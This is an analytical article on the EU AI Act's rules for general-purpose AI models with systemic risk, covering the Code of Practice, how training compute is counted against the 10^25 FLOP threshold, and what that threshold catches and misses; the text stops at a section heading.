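# The systemic-risk category for general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

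## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models and what the Code of Practice is

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every company that offers such a model in the EU has some duties, and companies with the most capable models, which form the Act's systemic-risk category, have more. Models usually enter this category because of the amount of computation used to train them. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic used to measure computing work. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also place a model in the category by decision.

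The Act sets out the extra duties in four short clauses. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter writes its own rules for how much risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable under those rules. It shows the rules to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which checks the company partly against them.

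### Models and systems

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, and most of it still regulates uses. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts heavy requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Limited-risk systems face lighter requirements, and minimal-risk systems face almost none. Developers can build all of these kinds of systems on the same model, so the model itself does not fit any of the four levels. Lawmakers added separate rules for models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation.

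The Act therefore distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the product around it that takes input and returns a prediction, a text or a decision. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on another company's model, the bank is responsible for the tool under the rules on high-risk systems, and the model's developer is responsible for the model under Chapter V. A company that makes both has both sets of duties.

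*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be used in many different downstream products. How the developer markets the model makes no difference. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Because generality has no unit of measurement, the Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, it considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

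A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. It does not have to be based in Europe, as the European Commission points out in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

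A developer can also become a provider by building its model into its own product, even if it never sells access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) exempts purely internal use only if three conditions all hold: the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model is not a systemic-risk model. A company may therefore owe the full set of duties for a systemic-risk model that it uses only inside its own European offices.

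### Duties for all providers, and four more for some

The duties of every provider are mostly about paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
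- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and if the weights and the information on architecture and usage are public. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model must produce the same documents as one that keeps them secret, and must also meet all the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

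Article 55 sets out those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model, so this work begins before release. It must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Separately, providers must notify the Commission that they have such a model.

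The Act regulates AI systems by degree of risk, but it sorts general-purpose models into only two classes, those that pose systemic risk and those that do not. The legal scholar Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this abandons the proportionality on which the rest of the Act is based. The criticism is a fair description of Articles 53 and 55 but is less fair to the regime as a whole, because the Act also requires codes of practice to keep risk management proportionate to the risks. The Code does this by having each company define several levels of risk within the systemic-risk category.

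### What "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk" mean

Two definitions determine which models the extra duties apply to and which risks a provider must look for. The shorter one, Article 3(64), defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...".

"Match or exceed" means that a model need only equal the most advanced models, not surpass them. "Recorded" means that someone must have observed the capabilities, and the European Commission's *Article 51* accordingly calls for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The definition is unusual because it uses "the most advanced" models as its standard instead of a fixed level of ability, so the threshold rises when those models improve.

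Read literally, this definition means that a model can stop having high-impact capabilities without changing. Suppose a company releases a model in January that equals the best in the world, and by December several rivals have far surpassed it. On that reading, the January model would no longer qualify, though it can still do everything it could before, including anything dangerous. The European Commission appears to accept that the standard moves, since it describes systemic risks in its questions and answers as coming mainly from the most advanced models at any given time. The 10^25 FLOP presumption, by contrast, uses a fixed number, so under it the January model stays in the category until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise or the Commission changes the number.

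In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of systemic-risk models. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

The Act uses "risk" in its ordinary technical sense, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by adding four elements that narrow this meaning.

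The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This phrase matters most, and it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a risk counts only if models at the frontier create it and weaker ones do not. Insulting or inaccurate text would not count, since small models also produce it, but expert-level help with building a biological weapon would count for as long as only the best models could give it. On a looser reading, a risk counts if it arises from capabilities of this kind, even if older models now share them. The chairs favour the strict reading. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, they urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their request suggests that the text alone does not settle the question.

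The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market". The wording sounds commercial because the Act is a law about the EU's internal market, but in practice the next phrase makes the requirement much broader.

That impact can come either from the models' reach or from harm, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a provider cannot wait for a harm to happen before treating it as a systemic risk.

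Lastly, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the companies that build on it and then to their customers. If thousands of products run on one model, a weakness in the model can affect all of them.

In finance, systemic risk means the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others connected to it. Carey notes that the Act extends the idea from failures inside a system to a technology's effects on everything around it, and concludes that this creates an open-ended category whose content companies end up deciding. The criticism has merit because Article 51 puts a model in the category for its capabilities, without anyone first showing that it poses a particular systemic risk, and the provider must then identify the risks. The Code limits this freedom by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological,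 radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Lawyers expect arguments over these clauses to continue. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, said at its launch that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

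### When the rules apply, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have been binding since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order a recall.

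Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, so this period is still running in December 2026. Newer models get no extra time, even if their provider also has older ones on the market.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it. Its best-known change delays the main requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, the definitions quoted above, or Articles 51 to 55. In Chapter V, it rewrote only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

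Before the amendment, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have made a voluntary document nearly binding. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. Under the amended *Article 56*, it can still set common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

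Outside Chapter V, the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a model's provider, or another firm in the same group, builds on that model. The Office already supervised the models themselves.

### The legal standing of the Code

The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one of several ways to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission that it complies through "alternative adequate means".

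Published accounts disagree on how much legal protection signing the Code provides. The legal publisher LexisNexis says that following a code under Article 56 gives a "presumption of conformity". *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law-firm post on Technology's Legal Edge, says it does not. A presumption of conformity comes from EU product law and is unrelated to the presumption about 10^25 FLOP. If a toy maker follows the official European standard, for example, regulators treat the toy as lawful unless they can show that something is wrong with it. If the Code worked the same way, a signatory that kept its commitments would start any dispute with the Commission in a much stronger position.

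Contrary to LexisNexis, following the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act. Article 53(4) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only providers that comply with such a standard receive the presumption of conformity. Article 55 repeats the arrangement for systemic-risk models. The Code's own objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the acknowledgement that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also wrote that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory that follows the Code to the letter could therefore still, in principle, be in breach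 of the Act.

Signing the Code does make the regulator more predictable. In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission promises that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". This is only a statement of intent, so a company could not rely on it as it could on a presumption in the Act. A provider that opts out of one chapter also loses the benefit for that chapter and must prove compliance with the matching duties in some other way.

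### The three chapters and the ten commitments

The Transparency chapter concerns the documentation duties in Article 53 and comes with a standard form for describing a model. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are for providers of any general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and concerns only systemic-risk models and their duties under Article 55. Signatories of that chapter make ten commitments:

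1. Write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how the company manages systemic risk.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model through a structured process, and describe scenarios in which they could come about.
3. Analyse each risk by evaluating the model, estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide by them whether to proceed with the model.
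5. Put safety measures in place throughout the model's life, so that its risks stay acceptable.
6. Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Give the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, and keep it up to date.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with the resources to match.
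9. Track serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.
10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

Most of these commitments follow from Article 55. Commitment 3 spells out the duty to evaluate models, Commitment 6 the duty of cybersecurity and Commitment 9 the duty to report incidents. Several others require the organisation and records that a regulator needs to check the work. Commitment 4 goes further than Article 55, which obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not set a level at which a risk is too great or a rule for when to hold a model back. The Code requires the provider to decide whether to proceed, but lets it choose the criteria for that decision.

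Some AI companies had already committed to decisions of this kind in scaling policies, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first published in 2023. A scaling policy commits a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

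## How training compute is counted and when the 10^25 presumption applies

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act leaves the Commission to specify in later legislation the tools for measuring those capabilities. Article 51(2) presumes, without any testing, that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The presumption takes effect without a decision by any regulator. The provider adds up the FLOP used in training, and once the total passes 10^25, the model is presumed to meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a) and the extra duties apply. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence.

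A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate it, and Article 51(1)(a) in principle covers any model that reaches the frontier on less compute, because that provision concerns capabilities and sets no compute threshold. In practice, though, classification depends mainly on the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recognise only two events that oblige a provider to notify the Commission: its model crosses the threshold, or it has heavily modified a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

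### What goes into the total

The Act gives little guidance on how to count training FLOP. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, the total includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), fine-tuning (shorter, more specialised training afterwards) and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material).

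The Commission's guidelines fill in the rest. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a provider counts all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- every training step that changes the model's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns, whether the step comes in pre-training or later;
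- the generation of synthetic data, if the data is not publicly accessible;
- the training of other models whose weights the provider merged into this one or used as its starting point.

A provider may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which test the model without improving it;
- experiments from which only the researchers learned something, including failed attempts at synthetic data;
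- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers during training;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory.

This broad count applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly changes the parameters.

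The Commission departed furthest from its outside experts on synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. It argued that such data is no more part of one model than a human-written dataset is, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. It conceded that recital 111 supports counting the data. The Commission followed the recital strictly for private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission exempted public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other data on the internet. Read literally, the exemption lets a company reduce its compute total by publishing the data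 it generated.

The rule on private data probably matters most for reasoning models. Developers train these largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that score well. These attempts seem to be unpublished synthetic data, so a provider should presumably count the compute used to generate all of them, including the failures. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training. They say they would not have expected so large a share a year earlier.

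The Commission's rule for combined models is also stricter than the one the study proposed. Suppose a company trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and builds one larger model out of their weights. Under the guidelines, the company adds up the compute for all ten, which gives 2 × 10^25 and puts the new model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default have counted only the largest of the ten, reasoning that such a combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already have. They acknowledged that this could let a developer hide compute by splitting it among several models.

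The compute used to train a large model does not count toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it. Suppose a company uses a model with 405 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), keeps the text private and trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on it. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating this text adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the new model's total. Training the new model adds about 9 × 10^23, by a formula explained below. The total is roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even if the large model took several times 10^25 to train.

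The rule is less clear when a company distils its own flagship model. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring the compute of the original model to be included for any distilled version. That contradicts the exemption for parent models, but it has some support elsewhere in the guidelines, where the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On that view, a small version of a systemic-risk model could fall into the same category regardless of its own compute total. I don't think either passage settles the point.

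Until the Commission or a court decides, a provider in this position has reason to ask the AI Office before relying on the lower count.

Because the Commission treats all of a provider's work on one pre-training run as one model, the compute total can keep growing after release. If a company launches a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 3 × 10^24 on later training, the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold during that later training. Recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment", so a provider might dispute counting compute used after release. The Commission nonetheless expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

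### Estimating from the architecture

Providers can choose how to estimate the total, and the Commission describes two methods. The first works from the design of the model. For large language models of the usual kind, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. If the developer goes through the same text twice, D counts it twice.

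The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

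6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. Later training hardly changes the result. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning added about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1%.

The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. This fits the Commission's method, which counts the operations a model performs. DeepSeek-V3, another older model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

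6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. The lower figure covers only pre-training, but DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on other countable work as on pre-training to reach 10^25.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 50 billion active parameters reaches the 10^25 threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion reaches it after about 17 trillion.

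### Estimating from the hardware

The second method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

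In one of the European Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. That is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds (N × L, the number of chips times the training time in seconds). At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, training used about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold.

The method can also serve as a check on the first. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and needed some 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25. That falls within the two to four months they report as usual for such runs. On the same assumptions, training compute passed 10^25 on the eighteenth day.

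The hardware method includes all the computation the chips performed, even for unusual training techniques, but it cannot separate work that counts toward the total from work that does not if both ran on the same machines. It also misses computation on someone else's hardware, for example when a developer buys synthetic data through another company's online service. The architecture method needs no usage logs, but its simple formula covers only ordinary training steps, so the developer has to add the compute used to generate data separately.

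Developers can often double a chip's speed by using less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally at any precision.

### How accurate the estimate must be

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin doesn't change whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the 10^25 threshold, since even 30% less than 3.8 × 10^25 is far above it. The margin matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

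The choice of method can determine whether an estimate exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer might therefore get 9 × 10^24 from one method and 1.26 × 10^25 from the other. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), here 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and lets providers use either method. A provider near the threshold thus has some room to choose the estimate it prefers, as long as it can defend that estimate as its best judgement.

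### Why the line is at 10^25

Recital 111 explains why compute is a relevant measure of capability, but not why the legislators chose this particular amount. They chose it late in the negotiations. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) for the fifth trilogue (the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission) still listed foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, among the topics awaiting a political deal. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of these models at all as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that introduced the systemic-risk category.

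EU lawmakers had a recent precedent for using compute. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that contained the first compute threshold in any government's rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump later revoked the order. Its threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) compares the two thresholds by training cost. It says very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, whereas many companies, some of them European, had spent more than $10 million.

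The most likely reason for the lower figure is that legislators wanted to capture models equal to the most advanced ones at the time of drafting, as Erben and colleagues infer. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in the same way. A rough calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, supports this explanation. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to a report cited in the study. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 35% utilisation and three months of training, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The last two inputs are assumptions, and the study's typical ranges for them give totals from 8 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25. GPT-4 would still probably have exceeded a threshold of 10^25, but it would have fallen below one of 10^26.

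The number has not changed since then, as the European Commission's current edition of Article 51 confirms.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission says this happens only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This rule does not apply to further training by the original provider or on its behalf, which counts as part of the original model.

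A company that downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it further on legal and medical texts becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. Training on 6 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and make the company a provider, while training on 500 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of the original compute, and would not.

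Modifications usually use far less compute than either. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B model on Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/25,000 of the one-third mark. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the mark at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

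The new provider's duties depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If it was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider takes on all the extra duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such heavy retraining would change the risks.

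A company that modifies a model below the threshold can also bring it into the systemic-risk category, because the guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to train any weights it starts from. For example, if a company trained DeepSeek-V3 on another 31 trillion tokens, the resulting model's total would be just above 10^25 FLOP.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For a model that entered the category by crossing 10^25, this substitute is always lower than a third of the true figure, so the original developer's secrecy makes the rule stricter for the modifier. If Meta had kept its numbers secret and left no way to estimate them, the company in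 the example would have become a provider after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

In the guidelines, the one-third mark is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed the mark. DLA Piper reports cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed what an open model could do with a modest dataset and far less than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines' wording, a company that does this could become a provider well below the mark.

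## What the compute threshold catches, what it misses and how it can be changed

The Act defines the systemic-risk category by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP can therefore include models that are far behind the best ones and miss models that match the best with less compute. Raising it would remove outdated models from the category, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

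### How many models are above the threshold

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list, which runs to mid-2025. It contains 33 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, from 12 developers. Epoch lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

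Epoch looked through recent releases from the largest companies, the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Where a developer had published enough detail, Epoch calculated the compute from the architecture or the hardware. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, based on the scores of models whose compute was known. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch classes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, including those for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

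The list also indicates how quickly training compute has outgrown the threshold. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

Forecasters expected the number of models to climb quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90% confidence range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and predicts that each year will add more than the one before. Erben and colleagues projected totals for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranging from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be useful for planning. Epoch's figure of 33 is near the bottom of that range. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the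 threshold in the coming months. That is roughly the pace the *Trends* forecast implies, and far below the top of Erben and colleagues' range.

### Models that are no longer at the frontier

The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, according to their July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that, on some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

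One of these figures counts companies and the other counts models, so they are closer than they look. The 33 models Epoch counted came from 12 developers, so in mid-2025 the threshold still covered about as many companies as the chairs had in mind. But it already covered models that are no longer considered advanced, such as the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023.

The number of models matters because the Code requires a risk assessment and a Model Report for each one, and the AI Office has to read them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one person for each model on Epoch's list from a year earlier.

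France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The only European models on Epoch's list are two from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modest increase in the threshold would have put both below it.

The chairs proposed four remedies:

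- update the threshold;
- give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- look into thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capabilities;
- publish enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the compute threshold would free the providers of all the older models from the systemic-risk obligations at once. A fast procedure for contesting the presumption would require each provider to argue its own case. Setting enforcement priorities would keep every model in the category but reduce what its provider has to do.

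Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In mid-2025 that would probably have been too high. Epoch estimates compute for 25 of its 33 models, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and GPT-4.5 is below that threshold at 6.4 × 10^25. The higher threshold looks more reasonable now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, the threshold would cover a few more models than intended today and would need replacing within about a year.

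A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid this. The median forecast in *Trends* is that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would take in 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a company planning a model could not know where the threshold would be when training ended, because that would depend on its rivals. Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when.

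A moving threshold would still rank models by compute, which is an unreliable guide to how capable they are. With Grok-3 as the largest training run, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch's estimates, that would have included Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, at 5.0 × 10^25, but excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model from February 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25. Both estimates are rough, but cases like this are to be expected as developers learn to get more out of the same compute.

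### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek is the best-known case. Pre-training its V3 model, on which it built the R1 reasoning model, took about a third of the threshold compute. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, nonetheless describes the threshold as covering all the frontier models of the day. They can both be right, because R1 came out in January 2025 and by July several companies had released stronger models trained with more compute. A model below the threshold can evidently match the frontier models of its day, but it may soon fall behind newer ones.

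In Epoch's check of its own method, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 scored like one trained with 2.0 × 10^25. Both models are from 2024, and the gap for Qwen is within the method's average error. The comparison is decent evidence that models just below the threshold can perform like models just above it, but neither Qwen nor the Llama model was the best in the world.

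One cause is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch cites highly uncertain estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At the lower rate, frontier performance that took 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the threshold three years ago would now take 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. At the higher rate, it would take about 7 × 10^22, which is less than the 10^23 the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

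Critics had made this point before DeepSeek. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls FLOP thresholds futile, partly because a more efficient training method had kept image classifiers accurate with much less compute. Results from image classifiers are weak evidence about large language models, but DeepSeek soon provided better evidence.

Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold, since the compute used to train the larger model does not normally count toward the smaller one's total. Small versions of flagship models are the most likely to fall below it. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP because of their size, but it puts o3 above that level. The Commission might still treat the small and large versions as the same model.

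The training total does not include the compute a company spends when people use the model. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it can take more of them. A company can therefore get better answers from the same model by using more compute per question. This is why Epoch did not try to infer the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores.

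Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They say it would break if developers stopped training larger models and kept improving old ones with additional training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while compute barely increased, and no compute threshold would be much use. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when the compute used to train notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

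Lowering the threshold would not help much. It would have to drop to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover DeepSeek-V3, and it would then also cover Qwen-2.5 72B, the Llama 3 model mentioned above and many others of their generation. It would still miss any later model that matched DeepSeek-V3's capabilities with less compute than that.

### The case for using compute anyway

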